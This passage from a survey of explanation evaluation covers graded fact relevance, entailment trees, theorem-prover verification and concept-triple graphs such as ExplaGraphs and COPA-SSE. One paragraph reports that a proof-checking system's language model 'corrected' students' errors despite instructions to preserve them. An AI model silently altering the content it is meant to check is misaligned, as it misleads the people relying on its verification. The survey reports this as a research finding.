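The exact totals depend on how Jansen and colleagues combined the two teachers' ratings. They averaged the ratings and rounded up, a lenient rule under which a fact counts as relevant even if one teacher called it irrelevant and the other called it extra detail. The teachers gave a fact the same rating 61 percent of the time, for a Cohen's kappa (the version of kappa for two raters) of 0.46, which is usually considered moderate. Most disagreements were by a single point, often because one teacher preferred fuller explanations. A missing fact is also not necessarily a flaw in the reference, since many of the 80,600 make a point that the reference already makes in another way.

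Their example of a good explanation that fails the automatic test is a question about what will most likely happen when trees are cleared from land. The answer is soil erosion. The rows of this table do not correspond to one another:

| Reference explanation | Generated explanation |
|---|---|
| A tree is a kind of plant. | Soil erosion is when wind or water moves soil. |
| Roots are part of a plant. | Tree roots decrease soil erosion. |
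| Plant roots inhibit soil erosion. | More deforestation means more soil erosion. |
| Removing an inhibitor causes the process to happen. | Deforested land is land that people have stripped of trees. |
| | To clear a forest is to fell its trees. |

In both explanations, roots reduce erosion, so removing trees increases it. The reference uses three facts to establish what the generated explanation states in one fact about tree roots. But the two share no facts, so a program that counts matching facts gives the generated explanation a score of zero.

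To estimate how often this happens, Jansen and colleagues built three systems that produced explanations of about eight facts each, then compared automatic scores with human judgments on 50 questions. The automatic scores already used the teachers' ratings, counting a fact as relevant if it was rated above 0 and an explanation as complete if it contained every reference fact rated important or core. The human judge instead assessed whether the facts led from question to answer without a significant gap.

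| System | Relevant facts: automatic | Relevant facts: human | Complete explanations: automatic | Complete explanations: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generator | 53% | 82% | 10% | 44% |
| Fact ranker | 72% | 93% | 36% | 72% |
| Fact templates | 74% | 79% | 21% | 44% |

The automatic scores underestimated relevance by up to 29 percentage points and completeness by up to 36. The templates produced complete explanations twice as often as the text generator by the automatic measure, but the human judge found no difference between the two systems.

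The human figures come from a small sample of fifty questions, and one of the researchers judged completeness, although a teacher agreed with 89 percent of the verdicts. Even so, the gap is large enough that a stricter judge would probably have reduced but not eliminated it.

A separate comparison on ranking facts is less convincing. Against the original references, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, had the highest mean average precision, at 0.57 to the fact ranker's 0.49. When important and core facts counted as correct, the fact ranker led by 0.63 to 0.61. But the fact ranker was trained on the teachers' ratings and RoBERTa on the references, so each model scored higher on the kind of labels it was trained on.

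### The cost of accepting more than one answer

Collecting several references is affordable when explanations are short. Inoue and colleagues paid 30 cents per derivation, or 90 cents per question, after a qualification test that only 45 of 256 workers passed. But according to *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), R4C is too small to train a complete question-answering system. Longer explanations also have many more alternatives. If each step has three acceptable versions, a two-step explanation can take 9 forms and a six-step explanation 729.

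A language model can propose the alternatives more cheaply. In *EduExplain*, Ahmed, Verma and colleagues (2026) used one to suggest sets of textbook passages, figures and activities that would answer a student's question. Human annotators reviewed a sample and rejected about one in five. The benchmark has 741 accepted sets for 321 questions, but 99 of the questions have only one set, and no set has more than three items. When explanations are scored by their best match, extra references raise the scores of bad explanations as well as good ones. Ahmed and colleagues therefore average over all the references when they compare groups of questions with different numbers of references.

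Graded relevance doesn't require anyone to list whole explanations, and the ratings are reusable. But the teachers found it hard to rate a fact without seeing the rest of the explanation, and a set of relevant facts may still not form an argument. Scores based on individual facts can also be higher just because an explanation is longer. Jansen and colleagues got their highest automatic completeness score by merging the output of all three systems, which produced explanations averaging 30 facts.

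Having experts judge the whole explanation works best for unexpected arguments, and it is the only one of these remedies that would reliably give the soil erosion answer credit. It also takes the most work, because experts have to do it again for every new system.

Researchers now often use language models to judge explanations, but the problem remains if the model is told to compare an explanation with a reference. *CGBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about clinical genetics, uses such a judge and acknowledges that it gives no credit for valid alternative readings of the evidence. A judge can instead assess the explanation directly. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), a model compares pairs of explanations for grounding, soundness and gaps without being told whether the answer is right. The study controls for length because such judges tend to favor longer explanations.

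Evidence about the judges' accuracy is mixed. In *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated 355 steps of medical reasoning and agreed well with the only human rater, a medical student (kappa above 0.66). In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), several older open models assessed highlights from human rights cases. Most reached only fair agreement with a legal expert on a sample of 30 documents, and the models often disagreed with one another about the same document.

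Human agreement is an awkward standard. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97 percent of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, yet their kappa was only 0.14. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly every case gets the same label, so it can be very low even when annotators almost always agree.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using explanations whose correctness can be checked. Each explained why a request was denied, and the researchers could determine whether changing the facts it named would get the request approved. GPT-6 Luna separated the explanations that passed this test from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. Luna's AUROC fell to 0.89 when the researchers asked it only to rate overall quality, so a judge is more reliable when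 it has a specific property to check.

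## Entailment trees and proof steps checked by a theorem prover

An entailment tree replaces WorldTree's shared words with a stricter kind of link. The question and its answer become a single statement at the root of the tree, and facts form the leaves. Every statement in between is a new conclusion that must follow from the statements directly beneath it, which are called its children. The root must follow from its children too. A tree for the armor question could look like this:

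- A suit of armor can conduct electricity. *(root)*
  - Metals conduct electricity. *(fact)*
  - A suit of armor is made of metal. *(intermediate conclusion)*
    - A suit of armor is made of steel. *(fact)*
    - Steel is a kind of metal. *(fact)*

A WorldTree graph of the same three facts would link them through the words "steel" and "metal", but readers would have to work out which facts to combine first. The entailment tree gives the order and shows the result of each step, so readers can check one step at a time.

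Writing an explanation as a tree also makes gaps easier to notice. WorldTree's explanation of water vapor never establishes that the water gets hot enough to boil. Anyone turning that explanation into a tree would need the statement "the water boils" but would find no premises to support it.

### EntailmentBank

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 entailment trees for grade-school science questions. Three trained students wrote the trees from WorldTree's facts, adding any fact that was missing. They usually started with the leaves and wrote conclusions upward until they reached the answer, and a different student then reviewed each step. This took about 20 minutes per question and 600 hours in total. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps. Half have one or two steps, and the largest has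 17.

The students used the looser, everyday standard of entailment. In a sample of 100 steps, about a third applied a general rule to a case. One such step applies the rule that species with similar characteristics may share a common ancestor to rhinoceroses and horses, which have similar characteristics, to conclude that the two might share an ancestor. Other steps substitute a specific thing for a category, as when "steel" leads to "metal" in the armor tree.

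As in WorldTree, the explanations justify answers already known to be correct. A system receives the question, the answer and the root statement, and must produce the tree. The task has three versions. In the easiest, the system gets only the facts that belong in the tree and must arrange them and write the conclusions. In the second, 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences are mixed in. In the hardest, the system must find the facts in the whole corpus.

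Dalvi and colleagues compare the system's tree with the reference tree using three F1 scores. The leaf score measures whether the system chose the right facts, and the step score measures whether it combined the right statements at each point. The score for intermediate conclusions uses a program that estimates whether two sentences have similar meanings. A tree counts as entirely correct only if all three scores are perfect.

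Their own system, EntailmentWriter, was a version of Google's T5 language model with 11 billion parameters, trained to write out a whole tree at once:

| Sentences supplied | Leaves | Steps | Intermediate conclusions | Entirely correct trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct facts | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3% |
| Correct facts and distractors | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6% |
| Whole corpus | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9% |

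The first row shows that arranging the facts was hard even when the system was given them. In the last row, much of the error arose before the system started building a tree, because the search found only 66 percent of the required facts on average.

Like other comparisons with a single reference, these scores can mark a valid tree as wrong because it differs from the reference. A system that combined all three armor facts in one sound step instead of two would get a perfect leaf score but a step score of zero. Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 trees from the easiest task by hand and judged 58 percent entirely correct, compared with about 36 percent by the automatic measure. For the hardest task, they removed facts similar to the reference leaves from the corpus so that a system couldn't build a different valid tree.

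Many of the errors were real, however. Of 100 steps sampled from imperfect trees, only 30 were correct entailments. Among the faulty steps, 41 percent repeated one of the premises and 47 percent drew a conclusion that did not follow. One tree was meant to explain the answer that a person cannot see someone in a dark room. EntailmentWriter combined the statements that one person is in the dark room and another is looking into it, and concluded that the second person can see the first.

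### Building a tree one step at a time

*METGEN* (Hong, Zhang et al., 2022) tried to prevent such errors by generating each step separately. It is now mainly of historical interest, since newer systems can generate a tree with a general-purpose language model, but its design shows why a single step is easier to control than a whole tree.

The system has a controller that decides which statements to combine and a set of modules that write the new sentences. Each module handles one kind of inference: substituting a specific thing for a category, merging the details of two statements, or applying an if-then rule. These kinds of inference cover over 90 percent of the steps in EntailmentBank.

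METGEN can work in both directions. Going forward, it would combine "a suit of armor is made of steel" with "steel is a kind of metal" and write that the armor is made of metal. Going backward, it would start with the root and the fact that metals conduct electricity, and write the premise that is still missing. That premise, again that the armor is made of metal, becomes the new target. The full procedure is as follows:

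1. The controller scores the facts and discards those that look irrelevant.
2. It scores every possible forward and backward step and selects the most promising tenth.
3. The modules carry out these steps and write new statements.
4. The controller scores the resulting partial trees, keeps the best ten and returns to step 2. It stops when it has proved the root or reached a depth limit.

METGEN produced a higher share of entirely correct trees than the 11-billion-parameter EntailmentWriter, by 1.4 percentage points on the easiest task, 2.4 on the second and 5.7 on the hardest, where it reached 8.6 percent. It did so even though it always combines exactly two statements, and so automatically failed the 26 percent of test questions whose reference tree has a step that combines more.

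The clearest improvement was in the quality of individual steps. Three students rated 100 steps from each system and found 70 percent of METGEN's valid, compared with 38 percent for an EntailmentWriter of similar size. Only 2 percent of METGEN's steps relied on an unstated premise, compared with 17 percent of EntailmentWriter's. This difference is expected, because a METGEN module receives only the statements it has to combine and can't use information from elsewhere in the input.

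### Disagreement about what makes a step valid

Whether a conclusion is one "a person would typically infer" depends on the person. Most readers would accept that a suit of armor conducts electricity because it is made of metal, but a strict reader could object that the armor might be painted. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, argue that a single yes-or-no question about validity forces each annotator to choose a threshold, and that these thresholds differ.

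They borrowed criteria from informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, and had annotators rate each argument from 1 to 5 on four properties:

- **Factuality:** whether each premise is true.
- **Relevance:** whether each premise, taken alone, makes a difference to the conclusion.
- **Redundancy:** whether a premise still adds anything once the others are in place.
- **Sufficiency:** whether the premises together give adequate grounds for the conclusion, so that nothing important is missing.

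More than 30 written conditions connect the ratings. For example, if any premise scores 3 or lower on one of the first three properties, sufficiency can be at most 4.

One rated argument was meant to show that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises are that the canyon's landscape has changed by becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the Grand Canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but the argument got only a 2 for sufficiency. The third premise adds almost nothing, and the other two leave open whether erosion or some other process widened the canyon. This gap could easily be missed in a list of linked facts, because every fact is on topic.

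Weir and colleagues applied the method to about 1,000 arguments that ChatGPT and GPT-4 generated for science and Wikipedia questions. Only 27 percent scored 4 or 5 for sufficiency, and nearly half had at least one irrelevant premise. Two annotators agreed on 79 percent of the arguments, compared with 70 and 61 percent for two earlier collections whose annotators answered a more general question. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, was 0.53, compared with 0.34 and 0.31 for the earlier collections.

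Some of that improvement probably comes from the annotators, who were four of the paper's authors and had developed the conditions together while rating practice examples. An alpha of 0.53 also leaves plenty of disagreement. The ratings are still more useful than a verdict alone because they show what is wrong with an argument.

The factuality rating was essential because a valid inference from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion. With the rating, no argument for a wrong answer to a science question received a passing score. The team did not rate factuality for the Wikipedia questions, because annotators could not be expected to know facts such as an obscure actor's birth year, and some arguments for wrong answers to those questions passed.

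### Translating an explanation into logic

A theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof using fixed rules of logic, can check whether a conclusion follows without asking an annotator. *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) mentions an early attempt, from 2005, to apply provers directly to entailment between ordinary sentences. Provers work on formulas, however, so the sentences have to be translated first. Language models can now do this translation, which is called autoformalisation.

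In first-order logic, the usual target language, the armor argument could become:

MadeOf(armor, steel)

∀x (MadeOf(x, steel) → MadeOf(x, metal))

∀x (MadeOf(x, metal) → Conducts(x, electricity))

Therefore: Conducts(armor, electricity)

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if ... then". A prover would verify this at once.

The second formula took some interpretation, though. A more literal translation of "steel is a kind of metal" would be KindOf(steel, metal), and the proof would then fail because no formula connects being a kind of metal with being made of metal. Whether the same English argument passes therefore depends on how it is translated.

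### Checking and repairing with Isabelle

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, built a system that uses failed proofs to improve explanations. It combines a language model with Isabelle, a program for writing and checking formal proofs:

1. The language model translates the premise, the explanation and the conclusion into formulas.
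2. Isabelle checks the formulas for syntax errors, such as missing brackets, and the model corrects them in up to three attempts.
3. The model sketches a proof in English, noting which sentences of the explanation are needed, and then writes it as formal steps.
4. Isabelle checks the steps. If they all succeed, the explanation counts as logically valid.
5. If a step fails, the model receives the error and the sentences involved, rewrites the explanation, and starts again. It gets up to ten rounds.

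In one e-SNLI example, the premise is that a woman in a wicker chair is looking through a photo album, and the conclusion is that there is a lady with a book.

| Round | Explanation (lightly reworded) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book. | Fails |
| 1 | A woman can be called a lady. A photo album is a type of book. | Fails |
| 2 | A woman can be called a lady. A photo album is a type of book. A woman who is looking through a photo album is with a book. | Passes |

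Most people would have accepted the original explanation. The repair adds a missing connection between looking through an album and being "with" a book, but the added sentence is close to the conclusion. The repaired explanation is logically complete but probably no more helpful to a reader.

The system was tested on 300 explanations from e-SNLI, QASC and WorldTree. With GPT-4, it raised the share that passed the theorem prover's check from 36 to 84 percent on e-SNLI, from 12 to 55 percent on QASC and from 2 to 37 percent on WorldTree. Pass rates were lower on the datasets with longer explanations. Explanations have one sentence in e-SNLI, usually two in QASC and up to 16 in WorldTree.

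Only 2 percent of the WorldTree explanations passed at first, but Valentino and colleagues, translating by hand, had found that the answer followed in 39 percent of their sample. This suggests that many of the failures came from the translation or the proof attempt rather than from invalid explanations. Another experiment also suggests that translation was a source of failures. The open model Llama 2 repaired only 7 percent of the e-SNLI explanations by itself, but 65 percent when GPT-4 did the translating.

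An explanation can also pass the check and still be false. Human reviewers found factual errors in about 2 percent of the repaired QASC explanations, including the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, although snakes are tetrapods and have none. Some repaired WorldTree explanations passed by just restating the premise and conclusion.

In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) improved several parts of the system. The language model now identifies the grammatical structure of each sentence before translating it, and Isabelle can call on several automatic provers to search for a proof. If they find none, the model extracts the logical relations in the explanation and uses them to plan a proof. The table shows the share of explanations that passed before and after repair:

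| Collection | 2024 system with GPT-4 | 2024 system with DeepSeek-V3 | 2025 system with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 36% → 84% | 25% → 69% | 41% → 95% |
| QASC | 12% → 55% | 4% → 38% | 17% → 90% |
| WorldTree | 2% → 37% | 3% → 31% | 7% → 73% |

The last two columns use the same language model, so the new design accounts for most of the difference between them.

The 2025 system also looks for mistakes that the prover cannot detect. A formula may apply to "all" things of a kind when the sentence was only about some of them. For example, the rule "all animals are mammals" might complete a proof, but it is false. The system therefore asks the language model to check each such formula against general knowledge. Removing this check barely changed the pass rates, which fell from 73 to 70 percent on WorldTree and rose from 90 to 93 percent on QASC. But when people inspected WorldTree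 translations made without the check, they found errors of this kind in 38 percent, so the pass rate can be high even when many translations are wrong.

### Checking each step of a model's own proof

Quan and colleagues mainly repair explanations of answers already known to be correct. Other systems use a prover to find the answer. Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, have a language model translate the whole problem into logic and pass the translation to a solver. Logic-LM chooses among several solvers and can use their error messages to correct the translation. LINC makes several translations, runs a prover on each and takes a majority vote on the answers.

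Translating everything at once is fragile, because one missing premise or mistranslated "all" can ruin the entire proof. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, propose checking smaller pieces instead. Their system receives a set of premises and a statement, and must decide whether the statement is true, false or uncertain given those premises. It works in three stages:

1. A language model writes a proof tree and gives its own answer. Each step of the tree has a claim and a list of the premises or earlier claims that support it.
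2. The system translates each step separately, and a program called Prover9 tests whether the claim follows from its listed support. The system keeps only the steps that pass.
3. If the model answered "true" or "false", that answer stands. If it answered "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the statement, and then its negation, from the original premises and the steps that passed. Success changes the answer to "true" or "false".

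The rule in the third stage never lets the prover overrule a confident model, because Canoğlu and Qara found that the models rarely chose the opposite of the right answer and usually erred by stopping too early. In one problem, the question is whether Bob is green. The premises state that Bob is cold and red, that cold people are smart, that smart people are furry, that furry, red people are big, that big people are kind, and that people who are kind and big are not green. Grok 4.3 correctly derived that Bob is smart, found no connection to being green, and answered "uncertain". The prover completed the chain and changed the answer to "false".

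The researchers tested five language models on four collections of logic problems. FOLIO's problems were written by experts in fairly natural language. The ProverQA problems require six to nine steps. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA are artificial and easier to translate. The table gives average accuracy across the models, in percent:

| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
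| Chain of thought | 80.9 | 65.0 | 87.0 | 99.5 |
| Proof tree, no prover | 82.3 | 65.0 | 87.4 | 99.9 |
| Logic-LM | 83.1 | 73.9 | 81.6 | 97.8 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 64.8 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Whole-problem translation by Canoğlu and Qara | 77.5 | 71.5 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Full three-stage system | **88.4** | **78.8** | 96.8 | 100.0 |

On average, the full system scored 5.3 points higher than Logic-LM, the strongest competing method, on FOLIO and 4.9 points higher on ProverQA. Both differences are statistically significant, but for individual models only one of the ten comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On ProofWriter, translating the whole problem worked just as well. Four of the five language models were small, fast versions, and stronger models might make fewer errors for the prover to fix.

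Writing a proof tree did little for accuracy by itself, as the second row shows. Most of the gain came from using the prover to answer when the model had not. When Canoğlu and Qara ran the third stage without any of the model's steps, using only the original premises, accuracy was already 86.9 percent on FOLIO and 77.0 percent on ProverQA. Adding the steps that had passed contributed the last 1.5 and 1.8 points. Adding all the steps, checked or not, lowered accuracy on FOLIO to 85.2 percent and left it unchanged on ProverQA.

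The checked steps are more useful as a warning that an answer may be wrong. On FOLIO, the models' own answers were right 87.4 percent of the time when every step passed and 78.5 percent when only some did. On ProofWriter, the figures were 91.3 and 65.5 percent. A user could see whether every step passed without knowing the right answer.

The prover can reject a reasonable step. It accepted 93 percent of the steps overall, but it rejected over a quarter of those that only rephrased a statement. It also rejected steps that used knowledge missing from the premises. In one FOLIO problem, it rejected a step that applied a rule about restaurants to Subway, because no premise identified Subway as a restaurant. In another, it rejected the inference that Beijing is not in southern China because it is in northern China. The official answer to that problem is "uncertain", but many people would agree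 with the model.

An accepted step can also mislead, because the system checks each step in isolation. In the Subway problem, later steps passed even though they depended on the rejected ones. On FOLIO, 12.8 percent of accepted steps depended on a rejected step. A reader who sees a check mark beside the last step therefore still needs to look at all the steps it depends on.

### What a passed check certifies

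A step passes when the prover can derive the formula for the conclusion from the formulas for the premises. The prover does not check whether the formulas match the English sentences or whether the premises are true. Canoğlu and Qara also do not claim that the steps describe the model's internal reasoning.

One of their ProverQA examples shows how a bad translation can pass. The task is to decide whether Michelle is creative. One premise is that everyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults can express themselves. "Either ... or" is meant to exclude people who do both. Another premise is that Michelle can't express herself, and several others together imply that she thinks outside the box.

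| | Condition for being able to express oneself | Consequence for Michelle |
|---|---|---|
| Intended meaning | Thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults, but not both | She must do both, since she can't express herself |
| Translation | Thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults, or both | She can express herself, which contradicts another premise |

In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. The prover first tried to prove that Michelle is creative and succeeded immediately, so the system changed its answer from "uncertain" to "true". The correct answer is "false". The proof is logically valid, but it has nothing to do with whether Michelle is creative.

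Contradictions among the formulas caused 41 of the system's 52 wrong changes, as well as 28 changes that happened to be right. If the system refused to change an answer whenever the formulas contradicted one another, 96.4 percent of its changes on ProverQA would be right instead of 78.4 percent, but overall accuracy would fall by 1.5 points because it would lose the lucky guesses. That would be worthwhile for anyone who wants to use the proof as an explanation. Quan and colleagues' 2025 system includes such a safeguard, which tests for contradictions by trying to prove a statement that is false by definition.

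That test can't catch a mistranslation that is consistent but means something else. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For instance, an unbroken curve over a closed interval has a highest point. Reversing the order of "there is" and "for every" turns this into the claim that for every point on the curve, there is a point at least as high. A prover would accept this claim, which is trivially true because every point is as high as itself, but the proof would be no evidence for the original theorem.

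Silent correction, *FaithformBench*'s (2026) term for translating an invalid step into a true formula, is the most troubling case for someone hoping to catch errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs with Lean, a proof checker popular among mathematicians. Experts found that the system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, roughly ten times the rate. One cause was a repair loop like the one Quan and colleagues use for syntax errors. Some of the students' mistakes produced formulas that Lean could not process, and the language model fixed the mistake along with the formula, despite instructions to preserve mistakes.

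The same thing can happen to a whole argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes an incorrect written proof of a true statement that became a different, correct proof in Lean. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) traces part of the problem to automatic proof search, which looks for any proof of the conclusion. It proposes dividing the written proof into segments and formalising each one, so that the formal version has to follow the original argument.

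Researchers can detect some mistranslations automatically. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses math problems with only one right answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the translation must be wrong. The test flagged 1.8 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's translations. The actual error rate may be higher, because a translation can change the problem and still have a single answer. The test also has no obvious equivalent for an explanation of why armor conducts electricity, where the English sentence is the only record of what the formula should mean.

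## Graphs of concept triples: ExplaGraphs and COPA-SSE

A concept triple consists of a head concept, a relation and a tail concept, as in (steel; is a; metal). The writer chooses the relation from a list but can word the two concepts freely, whereas logic requires an exact symbol for every part of a sentence. The relations in this section come from ConceptNet, a large public network of everyday facts in the same three-part form.

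The armor explanation could consist of three triples:

- (suit of armor; made of; steel)
- (steel; is a; metal)
- (metal; capable of; conducting electricity)

Each concept is a node and each relation is a labeled arrow, so the triples form a chain from the armor to electricity. Each edge represents a fact, unlike WorldTree's links, which mark shared words. The labels also allow a program to distinguish "made of" from "is a".

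Full sentences can express more than triples, however. The third triple does not specify whether all metals conduct or only some, and it cannot include a condition such as "unless the armor is painted". A fact with more than two participants has to be split into several triples, with nothing to show that they belong together. WorldTree's definition of boiling, for example, mentions a process, a state before, a state after and the addition of heat. The chain also omits the conclusion that the armor is made of metal, which an entailment tree would include.

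*From Chains to Graphs* (2026) takes the opposite approach, prompting a language model to write short statements as nodes and join them with a single link, "leads to". This preserves more of each sentence, but the link no longer specifies how the nodes are related.

### How ExplaGraphs works

*ExplaGraphs* (Saha, Yadav and colleagues, 2021) presents 3,166 pairs of statements, each a belief and an argument, about debate topics such as zoos and human cloning. A system must decide whether the argument supports or counters the belief (its stance) and produce a graph that explains why.

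One belief is that human cloning should be allowed because it would help medicine. The argument is that creating people solely to cure others is immoral, which counters the belief. The reference graph has four triples:

| Triple | Intended meaning |
|---|---|
| (human cloning; used for; create people) | Cloning would produce new people. |
| (create people; used for; body parts only) | They would exist only to supply body parts. |
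| (body parts only; has context; immoral) | Treating people this way is wrong. |
| (immoral; not desires; allowed) | Society should not permit what is wrong. |

The last triple makes no sense if taken literally. Many of the beliefs are about what people should do, but none of the 28 relations means "should", so annotators used "desires" instead. Readers need to know this to follow the graphs.

In ExplaGraphs, a graph must have three to eight triples, and each concept can have at most three words. At least two concepts must come word for word from the belief and at least two from the argument. The graph must also be connected, meaning that it has no separate pieces. To exclude circular explanations, it must be acyclic, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

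Other rules concern meaning. Every triple must make sense, and the graph as a whole must be non-trivial (it doesn't just restate the belief), complete (it connects the argument to the belief without relying on further knowledge) and unambiguous (it points to only one stance).

Software checked the formal rules while annotators worked, and people checked the meaning. Three people saw the belief and the graph, but not the argument, and judged whether the graph supported the belief, countered it or was incorrect. If the majority verdict didn't match the known stance, another annotator repaired the graph by adding, removing or replacing triples, and the check was repeated. At first, 67 percent of the graphs were correct, rising to 81 percent after one round of repairs and 90 percent after two. The finished graphs average 4.3 triples, and 79 percent contain a concept, such as "body parts only",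 that appears in neither the belief nor the argument.

### A valid graph that explains nothing

A third of the first drafts therefore obeyed every formal rule and still failed as explanations. Saha and colleagues give (factory farming; desires; banned) as an example of a trivial triple for the belief that factory farming should be banned. It is easy to build a valid graph around it. Suppose the argument is "factory farming harms animals":

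- (factory farming; desires; banned)
- (factory farming; has context; animals)
- (animals; has context; harms)

This graph has enough triples, permitted relations, short concepts and the required words from both statements. It is connected and has no loops. But the first triple only repeats the belief, and the other two mention the argument without connecting harm to a ban.

The graph explains little. With "animals" replaced by "millions" and "harms" by "feeds", it would pass the same checks for the argument that factory farming feeds millions. It would still appear to support a ban, although that argument counters the belief.

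### Scores in the original study

The main metrics are nested. Stance accuracy is the share of examples with the right stance. Structural correctness also requires the graph to obey the formal rules, and semantic correctness further requires the graph to have the right meaning.

To judge meaning automatically, Saha and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model to label each pair of belief and graph as "support", "counter" or "incorrect". Its labels matched those of human reviewers 68 percent of the time, so the human figures in the last column are more reliable. All figures are percentages of the test examples.

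| Source of the graph | Stance | Structure | Meaning (automatic) | Meaning (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, stance before graph | 87.2 | 38.7 | 19.0 | 10.5 |
| T5, graph before stance | 69.0 | 32.5 | 13.5 | 8.7 |
| Structured system, graph before stance | 72.5 | 62.5 | 20.0 | 12.5 |
| Human annotators | 91.0 | 91.0 | 83.5 | 80.3 |

The structured system estimated how likely each relation was between each pair of concepts, then searched for the most probable set of arrows that formed a connected graph without loops. This greatly improved the graphs' structure, but human reviewers still accepted only about one in eight.

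In the first row, a RoBERTa model chose the stance, and a separate model, T5, then wrote the graph without access to RoBERTa's reasoning. In the next two rows, the stance model read the generated graph before answering and was much less accurate than without the graph. Human-written graphs instead raised the stance model's accuracy from 87 to 91 percent.

Three further metrics each measure graph quality only partially. Graph-BERTScore pairs each generated triple with a reference triple and measures how similar their meanings are. Graph edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. Both can penalize a valid graph that differs from the references, even though the test set has two references per example. The third, edge importance, measures how often removing a triple makes a stance model less confident in the right answer. The stance model is used only for scoring,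 so a triple can be "important" without having influenced the system that produced the graph.

These models are now old, and results improved quickly. A larger T5 in *Explanation Graph Generation via Pre-trained Language Models* (Saha, Yadav and Bansal, 2022) reached 51 percent on structure and 35 percent on the automatic test of meaning. Twenty percent of its graphs were disconnected, 6 percent contained loops and 14 percent had too few concepts from one of the statements. Training the model to distinguish good graphs from bad ones improved results further. The most useful bad examples were drafts that human reviewers had rejected, because their mistakes were subtler than those introduced by altering graphs at random.

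### COPA-SSE and its looser format

*COPA-SSE* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2022) collected 9,747 explanations for 1,500 questions about cause and effect. Each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. For example, if a flashlight is dead, the more plausible effect is that its owner replaced the batteries. Crowd workers saw the right answer and explained it by typing a head and a tail and choosing a relation from a menu.

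Brassard and colleagues present the format as a compromise between coverage and quality. Explanations built only from ConceptNet can't go beyond the facts it contains. When one of the researchers tried to connect the dead flashlight to replacing its batteries, the only path ran through irrelevant facts. Free text can cover anything, but it is hard to control. One of the researchers read 1,200 explanations from CoS-E, a free-text collection, and found only a small fraction acceptable. The format fixes the relations and lets workers write the concepts freely, so they can explain any situation but still have to state definite facts.

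The argument about coverage is convincing, but the evidence for better quality is weaker because no comparison group wrote free text for the same questions. Five workers rated each explanation from one to five stars, and only 38 percent of the first batch averaged 3.5 or more. Brassard and colleagues then paid their best-rated workers more to write additional explanations, which raised the share to 44 percent and gave 98 percent of the questions at least one such explanation. That success is due more to selecting good workers and collecting more explanations than to the format.

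The ratings distinguish explanations from facts that are merely relevant. The top-rated explanation for the flashlight question includes the facts that batteries create power and that replacing them restores it. One of the lowest-rated explanations, for why someone went for a walk when the rain subsided, is that rain has a fresh smell, which is on topic but does not explain the walk.

COPA-SSE has no minimum number of triples, and 61 percent of its explanations have only one. The triples also don't have to connect. In one question, a man wakes up late and misses a dentist appointment. The explanation is that the man is sleepy, sleepiness causes oversleeping, oversleeping causes missing events, and a dentist appointment is an event. Most people would follow this easily, but a program that links only identical concepts would split it into three pieces, because it wouldn't match "sleepy" with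 "sleepiness" or "missing events" with "an event". An explanation disconnected in this way would not be valid in ExplaGraphs.

Brassard and colleagues allowed this freedom because their early trials suggested that stricter rules could make explanations unnatural or less informative. They later used software to combine the explanations for each question into one graph. The software merged concepts with very similar meanings, such as "shadow" and "shadows", and joined less similar ones with the relation "related to". Some edges in the combined graphs therefore show only that the software classed two phrases as similar. Saha and colleagues had excluded "related to" from ExplaGraphs as too generic.

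### Rewarding a model for better graphs

In *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2023) trained single models to produce both the answer and the triples for each collection. They started with supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce the reference outputs. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own outputs and learns to favor those with higher rewards.

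The reward had two parts. One came from a reward model, a second language model that had learned to prefer reference outputs to those of the supervised model. The other was the Graph-BERTScore between the generated graph and the reference. Training maximized the following quantity, averaged over many outputs:

reward model score + Graph-BERTScore − β × drift

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures drift, which is how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the supervised model. The coefficient β sets the penalty for drift, and a value of 0.3 worked best on ExplaGraphs.

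The table shows results on the ExplaGraphs development set, in percent, with the automatic measure of meaning. FLAN-T5-XXL is an 11-billion-parameter model from Google.

| Model | Stance | Structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, six examples and a list of relations | 95.0 | 27.9 | 13.8 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, supervised training only | 91.7 | 47.0 | 35.2 |
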